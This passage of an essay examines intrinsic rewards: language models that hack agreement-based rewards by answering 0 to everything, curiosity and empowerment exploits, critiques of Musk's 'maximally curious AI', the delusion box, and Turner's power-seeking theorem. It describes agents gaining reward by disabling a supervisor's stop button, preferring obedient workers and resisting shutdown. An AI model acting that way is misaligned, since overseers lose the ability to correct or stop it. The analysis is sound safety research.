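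The average reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write what looked like random tokens, followed by almost the same final answer whatever the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal policy, because if all 32 solutions to every problem give the answer 7, they always agree and earn the full reward. When the researchers trained the model for longer on one of the other collections, it did the same.

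*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a clear example. After 846 steps of training on science questions with this kind of reward, a Qwen model was asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water. Its reasoning reached the correct mass, 68.4 grams, but it gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel, after deriving the correct formula. Both responses received the maximum reward. The paper notes that the model had learned that giving identical answers earns reward. It had not yet lost the ability to solve these problems.

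*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) partly explains why rewarding agreement works. It proves that the reward drives the model towards the answer it was already most likely to give. Suppose that on seven problems out of ten, the right answer is the most common one and the model gives it 60% of the time. On the other three, the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. If it comes to give its most likely answer every time, accuracy rises to 70%, but it no longer gives the occasional right answer to the other three problems, which it might have learned from.

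In practice, learning to solve one problem can help with another, so 70% isn't a strict limit. But the calculation shows how a model can improve without receiving new information. It already gave the right answers some of the time, and training made it give them more consistently.

### The state of the question in 2026

To keep the early gains, Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training when accuracy peaks, which works if one has a small set of problems with known answers to detect the peak. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses rephrased versions of each question alongside the original. On three Qwen models, this kept the accuracy of the vote stable, while the ordinary reward for agreement led to a sharp decline. A model that answers 0 to every question will also answer 0 to the rephrased versions, so rephrasing alone does not remove the best way to exploit the reward, though it may make a model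 less likely to find it.

Researchers continue to propose new intrinsic rewards, including those in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026), which uses the gradients computed during training, and *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026). *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) tries to explain when agreement can replace an answer key, but still calls the matter unsettled. It lists reports of collapse, of models reinforcing their own preferences, and of right answers disappearing when the majority was wrong.

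It also cites evidence that gains can come from "spurious rewards or contamination". A reward is spurious if it doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. Contamination means that the model's original training data included the test problems or very similar ones. If a model improves with a spurious reward, improvement under a confidence reward is weaker evidence that confidence tracks the truth. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with random rewards, and the random rewards made their model collapse, so the effect of spurious rewards doesn't explain away their result. But many of these experiments used small models from one family, and tests on models with hundreds of billions of parameters were left to future work.

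### Confidence is not curiosity

Zhao and colleagues connect their work to research on intrinsic motivation, and confidence is an intrinsic reward in the sense that it depends on the state of the agent and not on a finished task. It is also different from the methods that ask a language model to judge what is good or interesting, because nobody asks the model anything. But it is nearly the opposite of curiosity. Compare the reward for surprise with one of the rewards that Zhang and colleagues tested:

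surprise = −log p(what the world does next)

confidence = (1/length) × log p(what the model itself writes)

The surprise reward is high when the agent assigned a low probability to what happened, while the confidence reward is high when the model assigned high probabilities to its own words. A language model that was rewarded for uncertainty and could choose its own problems would choose those on which its 32 solutions disagreed. In these experiments the researchers supplied the problems, so the models could only eliminate the disagreement.

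The formulas also differ in what produces the predicted outcome. In *Breakout*, the agent predicts where the ball will go, and the game determines its path. A language model trained on a confidence reward writes the text it predicts, so it can raise its reward by writing something easier to predict, much as the robot watching television static could make its world predictable by closing its eyes. Zhao and colleagues found that rewarding confidence can encourage careful reasoning, but the formula gives careful reasoning no more reward than an equally predictable stock phrase.

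Neither reward is the same as learning progress, which requires uncertainty to fall over time. A reward for confidence depends only on how certain the model ends up, so a model can receive it for working something out or for no longer considering alternatives.

### Reward without achievement

Agents trained on curiosity or empowerment can collect reward without making progress. Belikov (2026) describes many ways this can happen in the research agenda *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, including one he calls "camping on a toy". A switch with many settings gives an agent high empowerment because each action has a distinct and predictable effect. An agent that maximises empowerment may therefore stay at the switch, just as an agent that seeks prediction error may stay at a noisy television. Information gain has a similar weakness if the designer measures it over the current state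 of the world. Each throw of a fair die resolves log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, of uncertainty about how the die will land, so an agent could keep throwing it for ever and learn nothing about dice.

An agent can also use another agent in place of the toy. Suppose two agents take turns sending each other one of eight messages. If one picks at random and the other gives each message its own fixed reply, the sender's choices determine what it hears back, and it earns log₂ 8 = 3 bits of reward. When they swap roles, the other earns the same. Both could earn the maximum reward without ever exchanging a useful fact. A lone agent can do something similar with a notebook. If its reward depends on how well its actions can be inferred from the later state of the world, it can earn a very high reward by writing random symbols.

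Belikov also examines methods, such as Diversity Is All You Need, that reward an agent for learning distinguishable skills. For example, an agent that starts at the centre of a circular floor and senses its position exactly can divide the floor into wedges and use one for each skill. An observer can tell the skills apart even if the agent never moves more than a step from the centre. The method gives the agent no reason to explore the rest of the floor, and adding skills may only make the wedges thinner.

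Because rewards are commonly rescaled within each batch of experience, an agent can also explore less and less without any fall in its rescaled rewards. If three runs discover 100, 200 and 300 new places, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns these counts into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Three later runs that discover only 10, 11 and 12 new places get exactly the same rescaled rewards. The advantage formula in the language-model experiments rescales confidence in the same way. However confident a model has become, the solutions it is slightly more confident in still count as better than average, so training continues to increase its confidence.

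Belikov doubts that a better formula could prevent camping, because he thinks any reward based on information can lead to it. He notes that even people addicted to video games have to stop and eat, and proposes giving artificial agents a limited supply of energy. As an agent's energy ran low, its movements would become weaker and less reliable, so its empowerment would fall. It would then have a reason to leave the toy and look for food, even without a reward for eating. He also suggests combining rewards, so that a reward for novelty could draw the agent with the sliced floor away from the centre.

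Belikov has not yet reported results for these proposals. An energy limit should at least keep an agent from sitting at a switch until its energy runs out, but if food is next to the switch, the agent can eat and go straight back. His predator–prey world is meant to prevent this by making food scarce and able to run away, so interesting behaviour depends largely on the person who designs the world. He acknowledges that a combination of rewards can also stop producing new behaviour. For example, an agent that draws pictures might find a few orderly patterns and repeat them indefinitely.

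### When signal and task agree

The maze experiment by Burda and colleagues gives the cleanest comparison between success and failure, because adding a television changed so little else. Before that, the agent found surprises mainly by going into the next room, which led it toward the goal. Once the television was there, the agent could be surprised without going anywhere. This made curiosity a worse guide in that maze, though not a worse measure of exploration in general, because the agent now had an easier way to get the intrinsic reward.

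Much the same happened to the language models during training, although nobody had added a distraction like the television. At first, a model could become more confident by cutting out rambling and choosing the answer it gave most often, which was usually right on problems it was able to solve. After that, the remaining ways to increase confidence or agreement among its answers were mostly bad: dropping a second line of reasoning, abandoning a correct answer it rarely gave, or answering 0 to everything.

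Intrinsic reward and task performance don't always diverge with more training. The curious agent in *Super Mario Bros.* got further with more copies of the game, because there were always new levels to reward it and only a skilful player could reach them. A fixed set of mathematics problems doesn't provide new rewards for skill in this way when the reward is based on agreement, because agreement has a maximum and a model can reach it without solving any of the problems.

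It also matters how easily an agent can influence the signal without affecting the task. In *Breakout*, the player has to hit a brick to change the pattern on the screen. The maze agent could change the television picture by pressing a button, and the language models could change their confidence by changing their words. This control isn't always harmful, since the language models used it well for the first few steps, but it means nothing outside the agent corrects a misleading reward.

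In all these experiments, researchers could tell when a higher intrinsic reward no longer meant better performance on the task because they had another measure: a game score, a goal in a maze or an answer key. The reward alone didn't show the problem. For example, it went up when the model trained on DAPO collapsed.

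## Curiosity or competence as a machine's final aim

A machine with curiosity as its final aim would have no game score or answer key to correct it, so its makers would have to know in advance that whatever earned the most reward was also good for people. Schmidhuber and the entrepreneur Elon Musk have each suggested that this would be true of curiosity. Musk argues that a curious machine will seek out what is interesting and, because people are interesting, will try to preserve them.

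### Compression progress as a moral aim

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Schmidhuber suggested that the best and most moral aim for an AI was to keep improving its compression of what it senses. He expected a machine with this aim to do science, because a scientific law is a short description of many observations, and to create art. The New Atlantis (2009) described the claim as thought-provoking in its coverage of the summit but criticized him for stretching a metaphor too far.

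In the theory behind the talk, Schmidhuber defines the interestingness of data as the steepness of the observer's learning curve, meaning how fast the data are becoming more compressible for that observer. As a reward, this is

compression progress = C(old compressor, h) − C(new compressor, h)

Here h is everything the agent has observed so far, and C is the number of bits a compressor needs to store it. The agent applies both versions of its compressor to the same history, so it can't earn reward just by observing something simpler, as the robot that closed its eyes did.

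Suppose the warehouse robot has recorded the arrival times of 1,000 lorries at 10 bits each, or 10,000 bits. It then finds that a lorry comes every 40 minutes, give or take a small delay. The rule takes 100 bits to write down and each delay takes 2, so the record shrinks to 2,100 bits and the robot receives a reward of 7,900. Later it finds that delays are longer in the rain. This adds 50 bits to the rule but cuts each delay to 1.5 bits, for a total of 1,650 and a reward of 450. If the remaining delays are random, the robot will get no further reward from the lorries.

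Schmidhuber had already accepted this consequence in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007). A machine would therefore be interested in people only while it could still discover regularities in them.

### Musk's maximally curious AI

In an online discussion in July 2023, Musk said he wanted to make the AI built by his new company, xAI, safe by making it "maximally curious" and having it try to understand the universe (quoted in Scott Alexander, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He thought such an AI would favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars.

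He also did not want to program morality directly, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use and because he feared that a machine taught to be good could easily flip into its opposite. Some researchers call this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous double of the video-game character Luigi. Alexander doubts that it happens much outside contrived cases, and points out that if it did, a maximally curious AI could also flip into one that preferred dull moon rocks to people.

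Musk has continued to support the idea. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* quotes a video that circulated in early 2026, in which he said his intuition was that a maximally curious AI is the safest kind. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Breaks His Silence on the Terminator Style Threats* reports a post in which he said the goals of Grok, xAI's model, were curiosity about deeper truth and an appreciation of beauty.

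Musk restated the argument to the biographer Walter Isaacson in October 2026. According to an edited Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said that an AI's makers should instil truth-seeking and curiosity above all. He argued that a curious system would treat human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution, because a society spread over several planets contains far more to study than a dead universe does. He drew a separate argument for truthfulness from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer HAL 9000 has orders to take the crew to their destination and to hide the purpose of the mission from them, and resolves the conflict by killing them. He concluded that nobody should force an AI to lie. This conclusion doesn't depend on the claim that curiosity would lead an AI to protect people.

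### A machine for making puzzles

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, raised an objection during questions after Schmidhuber's 2009 talk. He agreed that science helps an agent compress what it sees, but argued that the agent could get much more reward by building a device that encrypts very regular data, such as a long string of zeros, shows the agent the encrypted data and then reveals the key.

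If the device encrypts a string of a million zeros with a secret key of 128 random bits, the result looks random, so the agent needs about a million bits to store it. Once the agent has the key, it can store the same string in a few hundred bits, as "a million zeros, encrypted with this key". It earns nearly a million bits of compression progress, more than a hundred times what the robot earned for working out the lorry timetable. The device can repeat this with new keys for as long as it has power, whereas the robot is rewarded only once for discovering the timetable.

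An observer with unlimited computing power would earn almost no reward from the device. It could try all 2¹²⁸ keys, find the short description immediately and be left with only the 128 random bits. But Schmidhuber's theory is explicitly about observers with limited computing power, which include all real machines, and such an observer does become able to compress a string that it couldn't compress before.

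A defender might require the agent to work for its discoveries. The device could then reveal all but 30 bits of each key and leave the agent to find the rest by trying up to about a billion combinations. The agent would work hard forever and still learn only about the device.

It would help more to reward only discoveries that carry over to other data. Learning how the cipher works might count, but learning another key would not, because each key decrypts only its own string. However, a designer would then have to decide which other data matter, and the proposal was appealing because nobody had to make such choices. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, likewise warns that data can be compressible without being interesting, a caveat he credits to Rayhawk.

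Schmidhuber and Herrmann's more recent *Position* defines interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from engaging further with something. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, study when past progress predicts further progress. They want to help self-improving systems choose what to work on, and they aren't proposing a moral aim. As a moral aim, the new definition would not exclude Yudkowsky's device, because the device would be an extremely reliable source of future progress.

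Yudkowsky's wider point was that people who propose such an aim tend to think of admirable ways to pursue it, such as science and art, and don't search for whatever would satisfy it most. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a maximum that people would find very boring. Under a definition based on complexity, for example, random noise might score higher than people.

He adds that xAI might not be able to install the definition it wanted. Suppose the company rewards a system whenever it acts curious, and the system uncovers Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It may have learned the goal of knowing exactly where everything in the solar system is. It would behave just as well in training, but once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because an empty one is easy to know completely. Or it may be curious only about things that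 already exist, in which case it might stop people from having children because new people would complicate its task.

### People compared with everything else

Musk is probably right that a world with people is more interesting than the same world without them, because cities, languages and jokes give a machine more to discover. But a machine that maximises curiosity would compare people with everything else it could make from the same land, energy and matter. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes this objection to xAI's plan, arguing that happy, healthy and free people are not an especially efficient way to produce truths. Alexander asks whether intelligent lizard-people might be more interesting than humans. If they weren't at first, they might be after the machine had studied humans for a thousand years.

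The machine may also take an interest in aspects of people that matter little to them. Alexander imagines that human fingerprints are complex and hard to predict, while human cooking can be predicted from a few facts about taste. The machine might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge.

The best reply for Musk is that people keep inventing things. A pendulum has only one regularity to learn, while a society keeps producing new music, sciences and quarrels, each with regularities that nobody could have found earlier. This makes people a far better long-term source of compression progress than lorries, and it gives a curious machine some reason to prefer a living society to a museum. But another source might be better still, especially if the machine is clever enough to design one. If it can make minds that invent faster than people do, it has the same reason to replace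 us with them.

Another reply is that preserving people would take few resources, since a machine with most of the universe could leave one planet alone. If the machine learns less and less from each extra unit of whatever it studies most, it may benefit from keeping some people for variety. But diminishing returns apply to people too, because they have so much in common. Suppose that what a machine can learn from n people grows as log₂ n. It then learns about 19.9 units from a million people and about 32.9 from eight billion, so eight thousand times as many people teach it only about 65% more. A machine reasoning this way might keep a million people and use the rest of the planet for something else.

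### Preserved but not cared for

Even a machine that found people more interesting than anything else might treat them terribly. Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies rarely fare well as a result. A curious machine might find suffering more interesting than happiness. Or it might find both interesting and let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. He recalls that scientists have made colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to experiments such as timing how long rats would swim before drowning. A machine might also dissect a few thousand people, learn the general principles and study crude simulations from then on.

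Even if a machine that maximised curiosity kept people in existence because they were interesting, it would not necessarily keep them free, happy or numerous. A mother sitting up with her feverish son would be relieved to hear that he has an ordinary infection. The machine would receive more reward if he had a disease nobody had seen before, and more still if it let the disease run its course.

A defender can answer that people kept in tanks would mainly show how people behave in tanks, so a machine that wanted to understand human society would have to leave it free. Musk's picture is similar. He told Isaacson that people would lose the ability to give orders to a system vastly more intelligent than they are, and compared their position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whom people watch from a distance without managing their daily lives. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people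 will find ways to be happy’* reports that he also joked, "I hope AI is nice to us."

The reply works for some kinds of curiosity. Field biologists avoid disturbing the animals they watch, but they usually don't rescue them from predators or disease, and other biologists take samples of the same species into the laboratory. A thorough investigator would want evidence from both the field and the laboratory. Chimpanzees are also endangered, even though people find them fascinating, because people want their forests for other things.

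Curiosity looks safer in people because they have other motives. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, a reply to Musk's plan, points out that most people want truths partly to make useful predictions. A doctor who is fascinated by a rare disease usually also wants her patient to recover, and she would be dangerous if she had only the fascination. Alexander says curiosity is an important value to him and that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, but he objects to making it the whole plan.

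Musk now also seems to want more than curiosity. In an interview with *Tablet* magazine in December 2026, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026), he said that people should "try to imbue AI with" freedom of action, freedom of thought, free expression and reward by merit. He called these American values and acknowledged that much of the world doesn't share them. An AI with these values would be much less likely to put people in tanks, but people would be protected by its respect for freedom rather than its curiosity. Musk would also have to answer his own question about whose morality to program.

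*Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Musk suggested in the same interview that resilient humans could be a safeguard if digital minds proved fragile. That would give a machine with almost any aim a reason to keep people around, but only until it had a more reliable backup. Earlier in the year, Zvi Mowshowitz had concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (thezvi, 2026) that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about human survival, provided that the AIs were conscious and intelligent. But in December Musk said that people should still be there alongside the machines.

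Alexander prefers an AI that follows orders, because its owner can change his mind. If Musk orders such an AI to be maximally curious and it starts cutting people open, he can tell it to stop, but he couldn't stop an AI whose final aim is curiosity. Alexander grants that Musk is trying not to make himself a dictator, but argues that choosing curiosity for everyone is also a decision about what the AI should want, and one Musk could not take back. An AI that obeys its owner has obvious dangers too, but Alexander's case for it rests on being able to correct mistakes, which matters most when nobody is sure what the aim should be.

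### An agent that will not deceive itself

A formal result in curiosity's favour comes from Ring and Orseau (2011). *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* considers what different agents would do with a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that the agent can program to alter its own observations. A warehouse robot with such a box could make its camera show a delivered parcel when the parcel was still on the shelf.

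The four agents are modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world consistent with its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones and plans perfectly. No real computer could run AIXI. The four agents differ only in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward signal it observes | Shows itself the highest reward at every step |
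| Goal-seeking | Observing that it has reached a set goal | Shows itself the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Makes its observations trivially predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | The weight of the possible worlds it has ruled out | Keeps observing the real world |

The reward-seeking agent chooses the box because the box offers the highest reward at every step, while the real world offers it only sometimes, if at all. The agent isn't mistaken about what it is doing, since its goal is a high number in its observations and the box provides one.

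The knowledge-seeking agent starts with a set of possible worlds whose weights add up to 1, and its utility is minus the total weight of those that still fit what it has observed. Suppose the robot is outside a closed wing of the warehouse and considers eight floor plans equally likely, each with a weight of 1/8. Its utility is −1. If it looks through the door and sees something that fits only four of the plans, its utility rises to −1/2. If it has programmed the box to show a blank wall, it will see that wall whichever plan is correct, so it can't rule out any plans and its utility stays at −1. The robot could use the box to turn the picture upside down without losing information, but no change to the picture can give it more information about the floor plan than the original did.

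Ring and Orseau also drop the usual assumption that an agent is safely outside its world, and let the world read and rewrite the agent's code. They conclude that, under reasonable circumstances, the reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its own code intact. Once the box supplies the highest reward, only damage to the agent can interrupt that reward. Of the four agents, only the knowledge-seeking one behaves completely as expected. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* draws on both findings, treating the takeover of the reward signal as the reason AIXI can't be made to solve arbitrary tasks and using ideas from the knowledge-seeking agent in a different design.

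These conclusions come from reasoning about ideal agents, not from experiments. Orseau (2011) proves in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that, for certain ways of weighting the near and distant future, a knowledge-seeking agent eventually explores whatever world it is in as well as possible. AIXI has no such guarantee for collecting reward. The 2011 version of the agent assumed a world without chance. In 2013, Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter published a version for worlds with chance, which measures how much the agent's beliefs change and does not treat noise as information.

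That later version also deals with Yudkowsky's device. Once the agent is sure that the device encrypts zeros with random keys, it learns nothing about how the world works from another key. So at least one kind of curiosity would not keep an agent watching television static or solving puzzles forever, although real machines can only approximate it.

But resisting self-deception is different from caring about people. A knowledge-seeking robot trying to learn how much weight a warehouse worker could carry would not settle for a faked reading, but would load the worker until he dropped. His feelings would matter to its utility only as something to find out. Resisting self-deception might even make the robot more dangerous, since an agent satisfied by false observations can leave everyone else alone, at least when nobody threatens its equipment.

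An agent can also avoid the delusion box without curiosity. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* describes agents whose utility depends on the state of the world according to their model of it, instead of on what their sensors show. A robot that wants parcels to be at the desk, and not merely to see them there, gains nothing from a false image of them. The method works only if the model is accurate. A person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. The method also doesn't settle what the machine should want, since a robot protected from self-deception could aim to topple shelves as easily as to make workers happy.

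### Control as an end in itself

An agent that maximises its own empowerment has a direct reason to gain control and keep it. Switching it off would reduce its empowerment to zero, so it would try to stay on, even without a built-in survival instinct.

Suppose the warehouse robot can bring about eight different outcomes, giving it log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, and a supervisor decides that four of them are dangerous. She stops the robot whenever it attempts one of those four, which leaves it with five outcomes (the four safe ones and being stopped), or log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. It would gain about 0.7 bits by disabling her stop button, whether or not it ever did anything dangerous afterwards. If she instead pressed the button at random a quarter of the time, the robot's empowerment would be three-quarters of 3, or 2.25 bits, and it would have much the same reason to disable the button.

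People can also add to the robot's empowerment if they obey it. Suppose a worker will do any of four jobs at the robot's signal, and the robot senses which job he is doing. The robot can combine each of its eight outcomes with each of his four jobs, for 32 in all, so its empowerment rises from 3 bits to 5. A worker who chooses his own jobs adds nothing, so a robot that maximised its own empowerment would prefer one who obeys.

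People who lose control of this robot have lost something important even if, as a defender might say, it aims only to be able to do things and never uses its power. The defender might also limit the measure to a few steps ahead, or to the robot's position. A robot that looks one step ahead won't make plans against its supervisor, but it may also do almost nothing, like the agent that never left its starting square. If the measure covers only the robot's position, the robot gains nothing from having an obedient worker, but it still has a reason to resist being locked in or switched off.

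Rewarding improvement in skill seems less dangerous, because control earns no reward in itself and practising a skill stops earning reward once the agent has mastered it. But the agent could still have a reason to resist being switched off, since it couldn't practise, and some skills, such as picking locks, are useful mainly for getting past other people's restrictions. These arguments are inferred from the definitions. The simulated agents described earlier had no supervisors to resist, so their behaviour is little evidence for or against them.

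While a machine needs people for repairs and electricity, it can increase its own empowerment by keeping them willing and able to help. People keep the peace with one another partly for similar reasons. This protects people only as long as they are useful, and a machine that becomes able to repair itself gains options by ending its dependence on them.

### What the theorem about power covers

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues study power in a more general setting. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, on average, over many possible reward functions:

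POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × 𝔼[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest expected return the agent could achieve from state s, R(s) is the reward for s, and the average is over a distribution of reward functions. The factor in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward.

To compare this with empowerment, suppose a door locks behind the robot, leaving it in a section with k bays, and it can stay in any of them indefinitely. Each bay's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If the robot is patient (γ is close to 1), it will settle in the best bay, whose reward averages k/(k + 1). Over a long enough horizon, its empowerment is log₂ k.

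| Bays within reach | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| 16 | 0.94 | 4 bits |

Both measures rise with the number of options, but POWER levels off because a sixteenth bay is unlikely to be much better than the best of the first fifteen. Empowerment grows by one bit each time the number of bays doubles. POWER also assumes that the agent responds to events as they happen, whereas the usual version of empowerment assumes that it commits to its actions in advance.

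Turner and colleagues prove that, in worlds with certain symmetries, the best policy for most reward functions is to keep more options open. Suppose a robot must choose between a door to one bay and a door to three bays, and each door locks behind the robot. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four bays in 24 ways. In 18 of them, the highest reward is behind the door to three bays, so a patient robot goes there. If being switched off takes the place of the single bay, the same count shows that the best policy for most reward functions is to avoid being switched off.

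The theorem concerns agents that keep options open as a means to some other goal. Such an agent gives up its options once it no longer needs them. For example, a robot rewarded for being in a particular bay goes there and stays. An agent that maximises its own empowerment never reaches that point, because having options is its aim. The case against making empowerment the final aim therefore doesn't depend on the theorem, which suggests only that the problem extends to agents with other aims. A machine built to maximise curiosity would also have uses for laboratories, telescopes and freedom from interruption, but it is less clear whether the theorem applies to it, because a reward for learning depends on the agent's history.

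The theorem describes only the best possible policy in a finite world that the agent can observe completely, and real training doesn't reliably produce such policies. The result about switching off also assumes that the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. An agent that cares mainly about its next reward may take whatever is closest. Finally, the states reachable through the larger set of options must include a copy of those reachable through the smaller set, as three bays include a copy of one.

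In the theorem, "most reward functions" means most ways of rearranging the rewards, and designers don't pick an arrangement at random. Someone who wants the robot to enter the single bay can choose one of the six arrangements that send it there. So the theorem doesn't give the probability that a real system will seek power. It also doesn't show that gaining power leaves anyone worse off, because a robot can gain power in the theorem's sense just by rolling out of a corner onto an empty floor.

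In the December interview, according to a translation by 虎嗅网, Musk recalled that someone at an AI safety meeting in Puerto Rico had proposed a different aim, which he thought was good. The AI would maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, leaving people free to do what they wanted as long as they didn't harm others. Such a machine would try to increase people's options instead of its own, so it would have no reason to turn a colleague into a servant to add two bits to its own options.

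## Intrinsic rewards defined by people's abilities or judgements

A machine that maximised people's freedom of action would need some way to measure it. Several research groups have used empowerment as the measure, rewarding an assistant for what its user is able to bring about. Other researchers use a language model trained on human writing to choose which events or tasks to reward. Neither method rewards the machine for its own surprise or control, so it has less incentive to dissect people or take charge of them. But both methods need information about people that curiosity rewards don't require.

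### A person's empowerment as the reward

In the standard approach, an assistant works out what its user wants by watching what she does and inferring a reward function that would explain her behaviour. It then maximises that function. The inference is difficult because people make mistakes, change their minds and sometimes don't know their own goals. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment avoids this inference, because it needs to know what she does and what follows from it, but not which result she wants.

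Suppose a warehouse worker is in a corridor and trolleys block both exits. Whatever she does, she will still be there a minute later, so her empowerment over her location is 0. If the robot clears both exits, she can leave by either one or stay, and her empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The robot's reward for clearing the exits is the same wherever she wants to go.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made this practical for larger problems. Their objective, effective empowerment, is

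𝔼[I(a₀ ; s⁺ | s₀) + γ I(a₁ ; s⁺ | s₁) + γ² I(a₂ ; s⁺ | s₂) + …]

where each a is the person's action, each s is the state in which she takes it, and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. Unlike channel capacity, effective empowerment depends on what she actually tends to do, because an assistant can only learn from behaviour it sees.

If the worker always leaves by the left exit, her actions carry no information, so her effective empowerment is 0 even though the right exit is open. An assistant rewarded for her effective empowerment gets no reward for keeping a fire exit clear if she never uses it, but it would get more reward if her habits became more varied.

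The reward is the logarithm of the probability of a future state given the person's action, divided by its probability when her action is unknown. If walking left gives her a probability of 0.8 of being in the canteen later, and the average over her usual actions is 0.2, the reward when she walks left and reaches the canteen is log₂(0.8 / 0.2) = 2 bits. The assistant learns these ratios by training to pick out the future state that actually followed a given moment from a batch of states that followed other moments, so it never has to predict a whole image.

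Myers and colleagues also prove that effective empowerment can stand in for the person's own reward, under strong assumptions. She must choose better actions more often than worse ones, her possible reward functions must be spread evenly over all states, and every state must be within reach. For an assistant that looks far enough ahead,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

where β measures how reliably she chooses well. High empowerment therefore guarantees her a certain reward on average. But the average covers every preference she might have had, including a preference for standing in a cupboard. An assistant could raise it while making life worse for someone with ordinary tastes.

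They tested the method in a grid where the assistant moved blocks out of a simulated person's way, and in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. With two blocks in the grid, an older empowerment method called AvE did equally well and learned faster. With more blocks, up to ten, AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random, while the new method did much better. In *Overcooked*, the assistant worked with a program trained by imitation. The table gives the average reward.

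| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. It followed the cook's lead because that gave the cook's choice more effect.

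These results show that an assistant can be useful without a model of its partner's goals. They are weaker evidence that empowerment generally beats goal inference, because the inferred rewards were so poor that an assistant using them did worse than a random one in two of the three kitchens. The tasks also favoured empowerment, since a cook with ingredients and a clear path has more control and makes more soup.

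### An assistant that stops at decisions

A year later, some of the same researchers applied the idea to language models that help people write programs. These assistants often get the first lines right and then misjudge what the programmer wants. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained one to write the obvious code and then stop.

The Empower method picks a random point in a finished program and uses a language model to estimate the probability of each token that follows. The assistant then learns to write the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.6, the running product is 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.55. With a threshold of 0.8, close to the one used in the main simulations, the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth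 to the programmer.

Predictability is linked to empowerment because a predictable token can carry only a little information about the rest of the program, so a person loses little influence by letting the assistant write it. But an unpredictable token doesn't necessarily give the person much influence. The assistant will also stop at a variable name that is hard to predict, even if the name makes no difference to what the program does.

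For training data, Ellis and colleagues used programs that Gemma 3, a language model, wrote when attempting 4,138 competition problems. The same model then simulated the programmer in tests on 554 new problems. With the help of one assistant trained with Empower, the simulated programmer solved more than twice as many problems as it did with the best alternative. This result may overstate the method's benefit because the assistant had learned from programs written by the same model, but the method also beat the alternatives when a different model simulated the programmer.

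In the trial with real people, 18 programmers each worked on one of two problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Neither the programmers nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. If programmers were equally likely to choose either assistant, a result at least that favourable would occur about 1.5% of the time.

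| | Empower | Untrained model, up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People rejected more than 90% of each assistant's suggestions, so much of the benefit may have come from fewer interruptions. The trial can't separate the effect of the empowerment idea from the effects of training and shorter suggestions, because the other assistant had no extra training. Only the simulations compared Empower with models trained to stop after a fixed or random number of tokens.

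### Counting the goals a person could reach

Information is an indirect measure of what someone can achieve. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals instead. A goal is any condition a person might want the world to meet, and her power is

power = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

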